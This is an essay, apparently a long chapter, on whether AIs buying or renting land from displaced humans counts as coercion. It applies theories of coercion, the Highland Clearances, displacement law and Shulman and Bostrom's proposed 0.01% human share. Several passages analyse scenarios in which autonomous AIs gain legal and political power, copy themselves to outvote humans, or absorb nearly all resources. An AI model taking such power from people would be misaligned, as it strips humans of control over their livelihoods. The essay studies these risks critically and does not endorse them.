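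Now suppose that running the AI for an hour costs ten cents. It can pick 100 crates in that hour, so an employer who cares only about price will pay a person at most one cent for an hour in which she picks ten. Her comparative advantage still gets her a job, but at that wage she would have to pick apples day and night for about twenty-seven years to pay for one year of her household's land, even at the old rent of $2,400.

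Barnett points out that the non-coercion principle is compatible with any wage, however low. In practice, a wage too low to keep people fit to work would probably show up as unemployment, because, as Korinek and Stiglitz note, employers have no use for workers paid so little.

The principle also compares trading with a situation in which each party produces what it needs alone. A farmer who owns fields can fall back on them if nobody offers her good terms. A landless tenant has no such fallback, so she gets very little protection from a guarantee that trade will leave her better off than she would be without it. She is also not a party to the trade that hurts her. The landowner and the machines both gain from their lease, as the principle predicts, but the principle doesn't cover the people who were living on the land.

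### Whether the new wealth would reach the tenants

Low wages matter much less if people have other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that most people will become vastly better off even as wages collapse. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They compare humanity's future position with that of Qatar's citizens, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and receive generous benefits while migrants do most of the work. They consider a tenfold rise in output a conservative estimate, and calculate that if tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

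With payments like these, the farmland example is harmless. Two adults would together receive over $300,000, and the $24,000 for land would be about 8% of that. The essay's tenfold growth is also consistent with the tenfold rise in rent, since rents in Barnett's formula rise in proportion to output.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives may live dreary lives and "perhaps even starve". They think the risk is quite small, at least for citizens of rich democracies. As evidence, they cite these countries' spending on pensions, health care and other social programmes, which rose from less than a tenth of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35% in the twenty-first. They add that the rich have evidently failed to stop this increase.

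That record is some evidence, but it comes from a century in which governments and employers needed workers. If people won their pensions partly because they could strike, the trend may not continue once their labour loses its value, as the commenter feared. The record also offers little reassurance to a tenant farmer in a poor country, whose government may have no data centers to tax.

The comparison with Qatar has another weakness. Qatari citizens receive the benefits because they are citizens and the migrants are not. AIs with the legal autonomy Barnett proposes would keep their own earnings, and if they also had a say in the law, they would be in a much stronger position than Qatar's migrants. Humans would then have to live on the assets they already owned and whatever taxes the AIs agreed to pay.

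A rise in total output does not protect people who can't adjust to it. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the Great Depression was partly an example. Farming became more productive so quickly that crop prices collapsed. Many farmers lost the value of their land and could not borrow enough to move to the cities. They also stopped buying manufactured goods, which made workers in the cities poorer too.

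Still, Korinek and Stiglitz are fairly hopeful about funding protection. A tax on wages or new factories may discourage work or investment, but a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. A government could therefore tax part of the rise in rents and give the money to those who lost by it, without making the economy less productive. The 5.6% and 10% taxes on the valley's other land are of this kind.

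Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest stopping humans from selling scarce resources to AIs, which would create a sort of human reservation inside an AI economy. They fear that people would otherwise sell, because AIs may be more patient and may earn more from the land, and so can outbid other humans. A ban fits badly with the principle of consent that Richard Sutton mentioned. It would keep the fields for a farmer's grandchildren by preventing her from accepting $800,000 that she may badly want. Korinek and Stiglitz also mention an alternative that would leave her free to sell, which is to give humans a regular income that rises with the price of land and energy.

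### Threats and their baselines

Suppose no such income arrives. A landlord tells a tenant that her hectare will rent for $40,000 starting next year, and she leaves. Whether anyone coerced her depends on what counts as coercion.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, gave an influential account of coercion in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, somebody coerces you if he wants to stop you from doing something, he tells you he will make it worse for you if you do it, and you believe him and refrain at least partly for that reason.

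The AI bidder does none of this. It made the landlord an offer, never spoke to the tenant, and does not care where she goes. A company that offers her a flat in the city just as her lease runs out does not coerce her either. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that on theories of this kind, employers demonstrably do not coerce workers into accepting jobs, because an offer is not a threat.

The landlord is more plausibly the one coercing her, because he did tell her to pay or leave. But a salesman also tells his customers that they will get no holiday unless they pay. On Nozick's account, a proposal is a threat if it leaves a person worse off than she would have been in the normal or expected course of events, which philosophers call the baseline. A robber's victim would normally have kept both her purse and her health, but the salesman's customer would not normally have received a free holiday.

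"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer, so he counts this proposal as a threat.

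The tenant could try to use the same rule and have the landlord judged by what she expected, which after thirty years at $4,000 was to go on paying $4,000. But then any shopkeeper who raised a price without warning would be threatening his customers, an objection the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made to Nozick's baseline. *Coercion (2026)*, a handout for an ethics course, says the shopkeeper's customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. And if rents in the next valley had already risen tenfold, the tenant could hardly claim that she expected hers to stay the same.

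Nozick later argued that when other people's actions limit our options, a choice among those that remain is still voluntary if those people had a right to act as they did. The landlord had a right to let the lease lapse, and the machines had a right to bid, so by this standard the tenant leaves voluntarily even if she would starve by staying.

Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion appeared in 1987, also used a moralised baseline, judging a proposal by whether it would leave someone worse off than she has a right to be. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought that several baselines could be useful, depending on what the claim of coercion was supposed to decide. A judge and a legislature could therefore both use the word correctly while reaching different conclusions about the tenant. A judge deciding whether she validly signed away the rest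 of her lease might look only at her contract and conclude that nobody coerced her. A legislature deciding whether the public should help her might start from what every member of a society can claim, and find that she has fallen below it.

This is sensible, but it cannot settle the dispute between successionists and humanists. Whether the rent is coercive depends on whether the tenant has a right to affordable land, and that is what they would be arguing about.

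Friedrich Hayek, who defended free markets, thought a seller could coerce people by controlling something they can't do without. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* gives his example of a person who owns the only spring in a desert and can make everyone else do whatever he demands. In Hayek's view, a seller without that kind of control can't coerce anybody by refusing to sell, however hard the refusal is to bear. A single AI company that bought all the land that could feed the valley would have power like the spring owner's. But if a thousand AIs each bought eight hectares, none of them would have this power, and Hayek would find no coercion, even though the tenant can't afford to eat in either case.

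### Force without a threat

The legal scholar Robert Hale thought that people often deny the coercion in ordinary markets because the word sounds like an accusation. Hale (1923) argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* that when a government protects property, it prevents violence and also stops people from peacefully using what belongs to someone else. A hungry person with no money may not eat a loaf or plant potatoes in a field, because every loaf and field belongs to someone else. No law forbids eating or farming in general, but property law closes off each way of doing so, so she has to work for an owner on whatever terms she can get.

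On this account, the state coerces the tenant on behalf of whoever holds the deed. If she stays in her field after the lease runs out, a police officer will remove her, so the AIs never have to threaten her themselves.

Hale also explains why bargaining power matters. Workers can threaten to withhold their labour, and he called the pressure this puts on owners counter-coercion. He thought that whatever workers earn beyond bare subsistence comes either from an employer's generosity or from this threat. Even without the threat, an owner would have to feed his workers, as he feeds his horses, because he needs their labour. An owner of AGIs does not need human labour. A tenant who can no longer work for anyone loses both her threat and her usefulness, but the law still keeps her out of the fields. The commenter's reply to Barnett nearly restates Hale's argument.

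According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, both progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives now use Hale's argument to indict capitalism. But Hale insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. By his definition, nearly every income results from coercion, including the high wages of a worker who could quit. A humanist who relies on him therefore has to admit that a fence keeping machines out of the valley is coercive too. Hale's argument can show that the market is no more natural than the fence, but not which of them is right.

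G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, attacked Nozick's appeal to rights more directly. If an action forces you only when the person doing it has no right to do it, then a justly convicted murderer isn't forced to stay in prison. That is absurd, because the locked door holds him whether or not he deserves it. Likewise, we can ask whether the rent forces the tenant out before we ask whether the landlord was entitled to charge it.

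Cohen also imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that will let out only one of them. Each is free to leave as long as none of the others does, but as a group they are not free. The valley could be like this. Suppose there are only forty well-paid jobs for human nannies. The landlord can truthfully tell any one tenant that she could take one of these jobs and pay the new rent, but he can't truthfully tell all four thousand inhabitants that they could all do so. This objection applies to Barnett's point about jobs in which people prefer a human, unless there turn out to be very many such jobs.

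The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti separates whether a choice is voluntary from whether anyone violated a right. In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), she argues that the libertarian defence of unrestricted markets relies on a rights-based idea of voluntary choice, and that Nozick's version of it contains fatal mistakes. One difficulty is circularity. If "voluntary" means that nobody has violated a right, a libertarian cannot defend a system of property rights on the grounds that all exchanges in it are voluntary.

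Olsaretti's *The Concept of Voluntariness* restates her account, in which a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. An objective standard of well-being determines what is acceptable, so neither a tenant's attachment to the view from her home nor a landlord's belief that hunger is good for people settles the question.

By this standard, the tenant who leaves to avoid starving does not leave voluntarily, even though nobody threatened her. The owner who sells her hectare for $800,000 leaves voluntarily, provided she could have gone on farming it in comfort. If the property tax had made that impossible, her sale might not be voluntary either. If every adult in the valley received $150,000 a year, a tenant could afford to stay, and her departure would be as voluntary as the owner's. How much money people have can therefore change whether Olsaretti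 counts their departure as voluntary, but it is irrelevant to Nozick's account of rights.

*Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market? (2022)* argues that libertarians can accept Olsaretti's account of voluntary action without accepting what she concludes from it. A libertarian could say, for instance, that the tenant's departure is sad and involuntary, but that other people owe her nothing unless they caused it by violating her rights.

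### The baseline each camp needs

A successionist who claims that people left the valley without being coerced has to judge coercion against existing property rights. If the landlord owned the hectare, the AIs paid for it, and nobody had promised the tenant cheap land, then the sale took away nothing she had a right to.

This baseline creates difficulties for successionists. Humans own nearly all the land because they were here first, and Sutton warns them against feeling entitled to anything for that reason. A successionist who agrees with him cannot easily treat the landlord's title as inviolable when it lets the machines in, because the same respect for title would let the whole valley keep them out forever if it owned the land collectively. Barnett has a different problem, because he leans towards judging laws by the welfare they produce and so has to be willing to change property rules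 if they leave millions of people hungry.

Humanists cannot simply use the old rent as their baseline, because raising any price would then be coercive, even when a human baker outbids a human farmer for a barn. If they count only AI bidders, Barnett can fairly reply that a family that cannot afford food is in the same trouble whoever outbid it. A better humanist argument is that a displaced tenant could usually sell her labour elsewhere in the past, and an economy of AGIs would remove that option. The baseline would then be access to an acceptable life where she lives, which is close to Olsaretti's standard.

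The minimum guarantee refers to forced displacement, and people can lack a free choice about leaving even if nobody has coerced them. The two camps could therefore agree to protect the tenant without agreeing that anyone is to blame. Barnett has said that mass destitution would be bad, and he could support a tax on land rents without calling the AIs' purchases wrong. A strict libertarian would still reject the tax because he thinks owners are entitled to keep their rent.

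They would also have to agree on what counts as an acceptable life, and in the valley the tax rate depends on their answer. At 5.6%, a household of three can stay and feed itself if it buys nothing else, but it cannot afford the additional $4,000 a year for the land a second child would need. At 10%, the land for that child costs $800.

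## The Highland Clearances and the law on forced displacement

During the Highland Clearances of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords removed thousands of families from their farms, usually because sheep farmers would pay more for the land. The most ambitious clearances took place on the Sutherland estate in the far north, where the owner had a legal right to end the tenancies and the people living there had no title to the land.

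### Why the Sutherland estate wanted sheep

The estate covered more than a million acres. According to the historian Eric Richards's *Debating the Highland Clearances* (2007), most of it belonged to the countess of Sutherland, who had little money but a very rich English husband, the marquis of Stafford. The families in the inland valleys were tenants or subtenants, and a landlord could begin evicting a tenant by serving a notice of removal.

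Wool prices had risen steeply since the 1770s. Richards reprints a report to Parliament by the engineer Thomas Telford, who toured the Highlands in 1802 and understood that sheep brought landlords at least three times as much rent as cattle. In 1805 the earl of Selkirk, who promoted emigration to Canada, wrote that it would be hard to find a case where the old tenants could match a sheep farmer's offer. Some, afraid of losing their farms, had bid so much that the land left them a bare subsistence. Selkirk expected nearly all the old tenants to lose their land as their leases ran out.

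For some years the Sutherland estate was reluctant to clear tenants for sheep. In 1786 its factor, or manager, opposed sheep farming because he thought that nobody else would ever settle there once the inhabitants had gone. In 1793 the factor believed that sheep could come in with "few or no families turned off". When sheep reached the district of Assynt, the new leaseholders had to promise not to remove any subtenant without providing an equivalent place in the parish. The estate also made special arrangements for small tenants who joined the army when its recruiters called.

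By the 1810s the owners had replaced these arrangements with a plan to move most of the 15,000 people in the interior to the coast, where they would fish and work in new industries, while a few large sheep farmers rented the valleys. In Rawls's terms, the earlier protection looks like a modus vivendi. The owners had spared people while they wanted soldiers and doubted that they could replace their tenants, and stopped when sheep became more valuable.

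### Patrick Sellar's evictions and his trial

Patrick Sellar, a lawyer from Elgin, collected the estate's rents and arranged its removals. He was also a sheep farmer about to take over some of the land he was clearing. Richards writes in *The Mind of Patrick Sellar (1780-1851)* that several hundred families were due to move at Whitsunday 1814, in the largest clearance in Sutherland up to that time.

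In *Jim Hunter reflects on the 200 year anniversary of the trial* (2016), the historian James Hunter describes what happened that June on Rhiloisk, Sellar's new farm in the valley of Strathnaver. Sellar had about two dozen men with him, including constables and his own shepherds, who would have lost their jobs if the sheep had not come in. In two or three days they made the farm's settlements uninhabitable by throwing out furniture and knocking down houses. One tenant, James MacKay, had already moved his family out. When he came back for his furniture, he found it smashed and the roof beams he had planned to use in his new home cut through. Donald MacKay, who was in his eighties, climbed onto his roof to protect the timbers and was badly hurt when he fell. The party left some houses standing for shepherds, but the former occupants received far less than the houses were worth.

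Timber was scarce, so a family without roof beams could not easily move back. Evicting parties also burned the beams for this reason, according to *Set Adrift upon the World*, a London Review of Books review of Hunter's book on the clearances.

The most notorious accusation against Sellar concerned a sick old woman at Badinloskin. Donald Macleod, a stonemason, wrote nearly thirty years later that he had told Sellar she was too ill to move. According to Macleod, Sellar answered that she had lived too long and should burn, neighbours carried her out with her blankets on fire, and she died five days later.

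Robert MacKid, a local judge, had Sellar arrested. The two men were already enemies, and Sellar had once caught MacKid poaching on the estate. In April 1816 Sellar stood trial in Inverness for culpable homicide (roughly manslaughter in English law) and other charges. A jury made up mainly of substantial farmers, businessmen and lawyers found him not guilty. Sellar then pursued MacKid for damages until MacKid signed a letter withdrawing his accusations and offering to pay Sellar's costs.

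Historians still disagree about the verdict. Ian Grimble, whom Richards quotes, called Sellar "the Heydrich of the Highland Clearances", after the Nazi official. Philip Gaskell read the report of the trial and could not believe a jury would have decided otherwise. Critics at the time objected that a jury of gentlemen had not given Gaelic-speaking witnesses a fair hearing. Richards doubts that anyone will ever settle the question. Macleod wrote long after the event, and MacKid withdrew his accusations under threat of ruin, so neither man's statement is very good evidence.

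But the case against Sellar concerned deaths and his methods of eviction. Even if the jury had convicted him, the estate could still have removed every family, as long as it gave proper notice and physically harmed no one.

### What the improvers and their critics said

People who wanted to reorganise Highland farming called the change "improvement". Sellar at first thought commercial sheep farming in the Highlands "one of the most detestable and abominable things possible to be imagined". He changed his mind soon after reaching Sutherland, deciding that families would be better off by the sea, where in many seasons a man could catch a day's food in ten minutes. The estate's planners expected rents to rise, famines to end and the landlord to stop paying for famine relief.

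In April 1817 Sellar wrote to James Loch, one of the family's senior agents, that the people of the interior produced too little to pay for the food they needed. He thought it would be humane to offer them a free passage to Pictou, in Nova Scotia, where each family would have a hundred acres rent-free for fifty years. He imagined telling them they could continue their miserable life in Sutherland if they preferred. But in the same letter he proposed to send a shipload every year until the land was empty, so he can't have meant the choice seriously.

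Sellar believed that nearly everyone would gain, including the people who moved. A utilitarian successionist's case for clearing the farming valley has the same form, except that it does not require the farmers to gain. Sellar needed constables because the families disagreed with him about their own interests. He could have replied that people often cling to a bad life because it is the one they know, but one would expect him to say this whether or not it was true.

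Telford thought it was in the empire's interest for the Highlands to produce as much food as possible at the lowest cost. But he also thought it "a great Hardship, if not a great Injustice" that the inhabitants of a whole district should have to leave their native country all at once to make way for sheep.

The disagreement was partly about how people had lived before the move. The planners wrote of recurring famine and dependence on the landlord. A witness quoted in the London Review of Books remembered cattle, fish, butter and potatoes, crowded prayer meetings, and "no want of anything". People tend to remember a lost home fondly, and the planners had a reason to make the old life sound wretched. Which description was closer to the truth affects whether the move harmed people overall, but not whether they consented to it.

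Landlords often resettled the people they removed on poor land at the edge of an estate, where they had to take up fishing or other work to survive. Many others emigrated, yet the population of the Highlands as a whole kept rising until 1851. Houston (1986), writing about south-east Sutherland, calls the causal link between removal and out-migration "varied and nebulous", and doubts that a definition of the Clearances should combine the two.

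A guarantee measured only by the number of living people and births might therefore have appeared to hold for decades. But the Sutherland clearances destroyed about 200 communities, according to Hunter, and most of their sites are still empty. Protected continuation also covers communities, so population growth elsewhere in the Highlands would not have satisfied it.

### Force and the coercive environment

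Nobody can now prosecute the managers of the Sutherland estate, but present-day law can help us assess which parts of their conduct amount to forced displacement.

The strictest rules come from international criminal law. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) lists what a prosecutor must prove for each crime the court can try. One of them is the crime against humanity of deportation or forcible transfer, whose elements Britain reproduced in *The International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2001*. The accused must have removed one or more people, by expulsion or other coercive acts, from a place where they were lawfully present, without grounds that international law permits. According to a footnote, "forcibly" covers threats, abuse of power and "taking advantage of a coercive environment", as well as physical force.

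Sellar's party used force in the plainest sense, but it is less obvious that the families were lawfully present, because their notices had expired. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles rulings on these crimes, quotes a decision by the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that lawful presence should have its ordinary meaning, which is different from lawful residence. By that standard, a family that had farmed the same valley for generations might still be lawfully present after its lease ended.

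A prosecutor would have more trouble proving that the evictions were part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. At the International Criminal Court, many removals under the policy of a state or an organisation can count as such an attack, even if it is not a military one, and the owners of Sutherland certainly had a policy. But judges must interpret these crimes strictly, and the conduct must be of a kind that the world's principal legal systems forbid. Most of those systems allow a landlord to evict a tenant whose lease has ended. The burning and the injuries might be crimes under ordinary law without making the whole plan a crime against humanity.

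If nobody does more than offer a higher rent, the case is much weaker. The footnote's examples, such as detention and fear of violence, all involve a person or group with power over the victim, although one could call a valley where nobody can afford food a coercive environment. In a case against three Kenyans, judges of the International Criminal Court held that the prosecutor must link the accused person's acts to the victim's departure. If a thousand AIs each outbid a few tenants, it may be impossible to show that any one bid forced a particular tenant out, and the bidders need not share a policy.

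### Agreement without a real choice

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) considered consent in the case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison at Foča in Bosnia where Serb forces held non-Serb men during the war of the 1990s. Thirty-five prisoners crossed into Montenegro in what the guards called an exchange. The trial judges found that these men had gone freely. Witnesses had described prisoners overjoyed to hear their names called, and some prisoners had asked to go.

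In 2003 the appeal judges overturned this finding, noting that the guards had beaten many of the prisoners, including one of the thirty-five, who lost several teeth after giving another man an extra slice of bread. Anyone would be glad to leave such a place. The judges held that "it is the absence of genuine choice that makes displacement unlawful", and that circumstances can make a person's expressed consent worthless.

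This principle is most useful for a clearance in which the landlord behaved relatively well. Around 1840, Lord Dunmore's only profitable tenant on the island of Harris was a sheep farmer, who refused to renew his lease unless he also got the land at Borve. Dunmore gave the people of Borve three years' notice. He cancelled their overdue rent, offered a fair price for their cattle and promised most of them free passage to Canada, with land elsewhere on the island for the old and infirm. Richards reports that they at first thought this generous and did not object. Later they refused to go, and Dunmore's agents called in troops.

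By the tribunal's reasoning, the people's early agreement would count for little, because Dunmore had never given them the option of staying, only a choice of how to leave. Some time after the eviction, they asked Dunmore to renew his offer, and more than 600 eventually sailed to Canada. That decision was more nearly their own, but they made it after they had lost Borve.

"Genuine choice" sounds very close to Olsaretti's standard for voluntary choice. But the judges were dealing with men who had been unlawfully locked up and beaten. They did not have to decide whether a lawful rent could also deprive a person of a genuine choice, and they gave no indication of how high such a rent would have to be.

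The tribunal also held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, that an agreement between political or military leaders cannot make a displacement lawful; each person has to consent. Under this rule, a government could not give away the valley farmers' homes by signing a treaty with the machines.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Article 10 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, forbids forcibly removing indigenous peoples from their lands. Nobody may relocate them without their free, prior and informed consent and an agreement on fair compensation, with the option of return where possible. They must therefore be able to refuse without suffering for it, have the chance to do so before anyone makes the decision, and know what they are agreeing to.

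The Sutherland evictions would fail this test. Richards writes that Highland landlords rarely, if ever, consulted the common people about their future. Article 10 may not have protected them, however, because the declaration doesn't define "indigenous" and it is debatable whether Gaelic-speaking Highlanders qualified. Farmers whose grandparents had moved to the valley from a city almost certainly would not qualify. Article 10 also gives the right of consent to a people as a group, so it does not settle what should happen to a family that wants to stay when most of its neighbours have agreed to go.

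The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement* (2004) cover everyone but, like the declaration, are not a binding treaty. They prohibit arbitrary displacement, including displacement for large development projects not justified by "compelling and overriding public interests". Authorities must first explore every feasible alternative. In most non-emergency cases, a legally authorized state body must make the decision, and the people affected must have full information and access to a court. The authorities must also seek these people's free and informed consent, though this does not require them to obtain it. States have a particular obligation to protect indigenous peoples, peasants and others who depend on and are attached to their land.

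The Sutherland estate's managers would have broken several of these rules, since a private owner made the decision and nobody sought the tenants' consent. Fear of famine would not have excused them, because the principles allow evacuation in a disaster only while people's health or safety requires it, and the estate meant its tenants to leave permanently.

Still, a government could have followed the whole procedure, listened to every objection and cleared the valleys anyway, on the grounds that the country needed wool and cheaper food. If artificial minds had moral and political standing, their interests would count as public interests too. A ban on displacement that kept an exception for the public interest would then protect the farmers only if it specified that no benefit to other minds could justify removing them.

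The word "relocate" creates a different gap. Under Article 10, anyone who wants to move a people must ask them first. A landlord who raises the rent asks the tenant only for money, so she can refuse to pay but has no relocation plan to reject.

### Rules that mention prices

International guidance on housing comes closer. In March 2006 Miloon Kothari, who advised the United Nations Commission on Human Rights on housing, proposed to it the *Basic principles and guidelines on development-based evictions and displacement*. His definition of forced eviction includes omissions as well as acts, so a government can be responsible for an eviction it failed to prevent. The rules protect people whether or not they hold title. Under these rules, governments should protect residents against "physical or economic pressures" to leave when land or housing becomes more expensive. In a chapter on housing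 rights, Brookings (2016) also lists "market-based evictions" alongside displacement for dams and roads.

Under Kothari's rules, the tenants whom Selkirk saw losing to higher bidders would have had a complaint even if nobody had damaged their homes. It would have been mainly against the government, for failing to intervene in the market, because Kothari gives the main obligation to states, though he says private landlords also have some responsibility.

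His proposals were guidelines, however, and they call for "sufficient protection" without specifying how much that is or who should pay for it. International law therefore covers soldiers, threats and prisons more clearly than the pressure that would be most likely to empty the valley if the machines obeyed the law.

### What the Crofters Act added

Sutherland eventually got a binding law against some of this pressure. In the early 1880s crofters, the small tenants of the Highlands, protested against their landlords, violently in some places, and Prime Minister William Gladstone's government set up a commission of inquiry. Angus MacKay, who had been eleven when Sellar's party came to Strathnaver, testified in 1883. He said he had run from his bed and tried to cross the river with his three-year-old brother on his back. The boy panicked, and both nearly drowned before a woman pulled them out.

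In 1886 Parliament passed the Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act, which applied to small tenants in the crofting parishes of seven northern and western counties. A landlord could no longer evict a crofter who paid the rent and kept to other conditions, such as not subdividing the land. Either party could ask a new Crofters Commission to fix a fair rent, which then stood for seven years. Crofters could claim compensation for improvements such as buildings and drains when they left, and could bequeath the tenancy to a family member.

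This was much closer to the minimum guarantee than a ban on violence. It protected people who had no title, and could protect their descendants too. It also stopped landlords from getting around the ban on eviction by demanding a rent that only a sheep farmer could pay. The landlord bore most of the cost. In the farming valley, an owner limited to a fair rent of $4,000 a hectare would forgo the other $36,000 that the machines were offering, whereas the tax on land rents would spread the cost over many owners.

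A no-displacement clause meant to cover lawful outbidding would need something like these provisions. It would have to give people a right to stay whether or not they owned the land, limit what they must pay to stay, and specify who makes up the difference.

The Act did little for cottars, who had a house but hardly any land, and it left most of the cleared valleys as sheep farms, although later laws resettled some of them. A landlord who paid compensation could also take land back for a purpose the commission considered reasonable. The protection came more than seventy years after the evictions at Rhiloisk, by which time crofters had organised and many had recently gained the vote. Landlords who disliked the law obeyed it because Parliament could make them, so their obedience is no evidence that they had come to accept its principle. In the valley, an equivalent law would need someone who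 could still enforce it against the machines.

The Act's protection also depended on crofters being able to earn a living, since anyone who fell a year behind with the rent could still lose the croft. If AIs took over all paid work, a tenant with no other income could lose her land even if her rent had not risen.

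## Shulman and Bostrom's small reserved share for humans

A tenant without paid work could still keep her land if she had another income. One way to provide it is to set aside part of the world's resources for humans and leave the rest to artificial minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from the possibility that artificial minds will have a better moral claim to everything than humans do. They suggest that one ten-thousandth of the total might be enough for humans.

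### How a digital mind could be a super-beneficiary

In 1974 Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", which gain far more from any sacrifice than their victims lose. A theory that only adds up well-being seems to require sacrificing everyone to such a monster. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the less pejorative term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and describe nine ways it might become a super-beneficiary.

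The simplest is that digital minds may need little energy to run. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. If each of those months is as good as a human one, the digital minds produce 120 times as much good from the same energy.

Each month of a digital mind's life might also be better than a month of a human's. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of ever reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have given animals pains more intense than any of their pleasures. An engineer could build a mind whose pleasures are as strong as our worst pains, and leave out the boredom that makes pleasures fade.

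Not everyone thinks well-being consists of pleasure. If it means getting what you want, an engineer could make minds that are very easy to satisfy, for example because they want there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would refuse to count such an odd wish, but a digital mind could also want friendship and knowledge and find them in a virtual world using few resources. If well-being includes achievement and virtue, a machine could pursue huge projects without tiring and never do anything wrong. A mind running a thousand times faster than ours would live through a thousand years in one, but it would need roughly a thousand times the hardware, so speed matters less than one might expect.

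*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, finds several gaps in this argument. Shulman and Bostrom list rapid copying as one of the nine ways, but a large population of digital minds is not necessarily efficient. They give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans. And a mind that never got bored might repeat one pleasure forever, which would be a poor life if a good life needs some variety.

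These objections weaken particular routes, but Shulman and Bostrom need only one route to work. Their assumption about consciousness matters more because every route based on pleasure depends on it.

### Why equal treatment could ruin humans

If super-beneficiaries exist and only total welfare counts, humans should hand over everything they own and die out once they are no longer useful. Most people reject that conclusion, and under many moral theories you may keep your property even if somebody else would enjoy it more. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans could lose nearly everything even under principles most people already accept.

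Suppose a government pays out $80 trillion a year as a basic income, split equally among eight billion humans, so that each gets $10,000. Digital minds with the same right to the payment then copy themselves until there are 800 billion of them, and everyone's share falls to about $99. A digital mind may be able to live on that, but a human can't. Paying whoever benefits most would be even worse for humans, because the money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year.

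The Arb Research critique replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others do not, and few people call this unfair. A government could likewise pay humans more because they need more. This is a good answer as long as the number of claimants stays fixed. If that number doubles every month, even payments based on need will soon use up the budget.

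Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect that a society would have to limit how fast digital minds reproduce. To test whether this is discrimination, they imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would surely limit that too, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. Voting raises the same problem, since anyone who could afford a billion copies of himself could win every election. One solution is to make him and his copies share one vote.

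### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies and give the shares and both estimates for policy C. The figure of less than 1% for policy A assumes that digital minds are 120 times as efficient as humans.

| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get | Value if only total welfare counts | Value from an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | less than 1% of the best | the best |
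| B | 0% | 100% | the best | nothing |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 99.99% of the best | perhaps over 90% of the best |

The case for C is clearest before anyone knows who will win. Suppose the two camps would otherwise fight, with A and B equally likely to result. By her own standard, the humanist can expect half the value of her best outcome from fighting and 90% from C. By his, the utilitarian can expect about half from fighting and 99.99% from C. The humanist should refuse C only if she thinks she is more than 90% likely to win, and the utilitarian only if he is practically certain that he will.

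As Arb Research points out in its critique, the 90% figure needs more support than the paper gives it. Shulman and Bostrom presumably think that extra wealth does less and less for people who already have a lot, but how fast its value falls makes a great difference.

Suppose each tenfold rise in resources adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity uses now, so taking all of it under A would be worth about 13.3 tenfold rises. Under C humans would get one ten-thousandth as much, which removes four of those rises and leaves 9.3, or 70% of the gain. For humans to keep 90%, A would have to be worth forty tenfold rises.

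Suppose instead that there is a limit to how good a human life can get, and that a person's distance from it is inversely proportional to her resources. Someone with ten times today's resources would then have 90% of everything she could gain from today's level, and C would give her that once total resources had grown 100,000-fold. The claim is therefore plausible if there is such a limit. However, Bostrom had suggested in an earlier paper that future humans might find new ways to live extremely well that require a lot of resources, in which case losing 99.99% would be a greater loss to them.

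### How much 0.01% is

The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year. If the split took effect today, humans would get $12 billion a year, or about $1.50 each. Their share would equal today's whole economy only once output had grown 10,000-fold, which would take about 310 years at 3% annual growth or 35 years at 30%. Until then, people would starve on the percentage alone, so the agreement would also need a minimum payment.

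The same percentage can be generous or useless depending on what it is a share of. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so 0.01% of that light could supply about 220,000 Earths. But 0.01% of Earth's land is less than two square metres per person. In the farming valley, 0.01% of the 8,000 hectares is 0.8 hectares, enough to feed four of the four thousand inhabitants.

Giving people 0.01% of all income does not solve this. In the wage formula Matthew Barnett uses, with land receiving a tenth of all income, humans who spent their whole share on rent could afford only a thousandth of the land. The valley's inhabitants could rent only eight of the 800 hectares they need. They might be as rich as we are now in everything machines can make more of and still be unable to stay where they live. If the machines took planets apart for their metals, Earth would exceed the humans'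 share, because it contains about 0.2% of the matter in the solar system's planets. It would fit within the share once the machines had spread to a few dozen similar systems.

Bostrom and Shulman repeat the three policies in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a later list of tentative claims, and add some possible minimums. They think the case is strongest for giving everybody a fantastically good life, somewhat weaker for giving each person a quadrillionth of the resources in the reachable universe, and weaker again for letting present humanity control a significant fraction, such as 10%.

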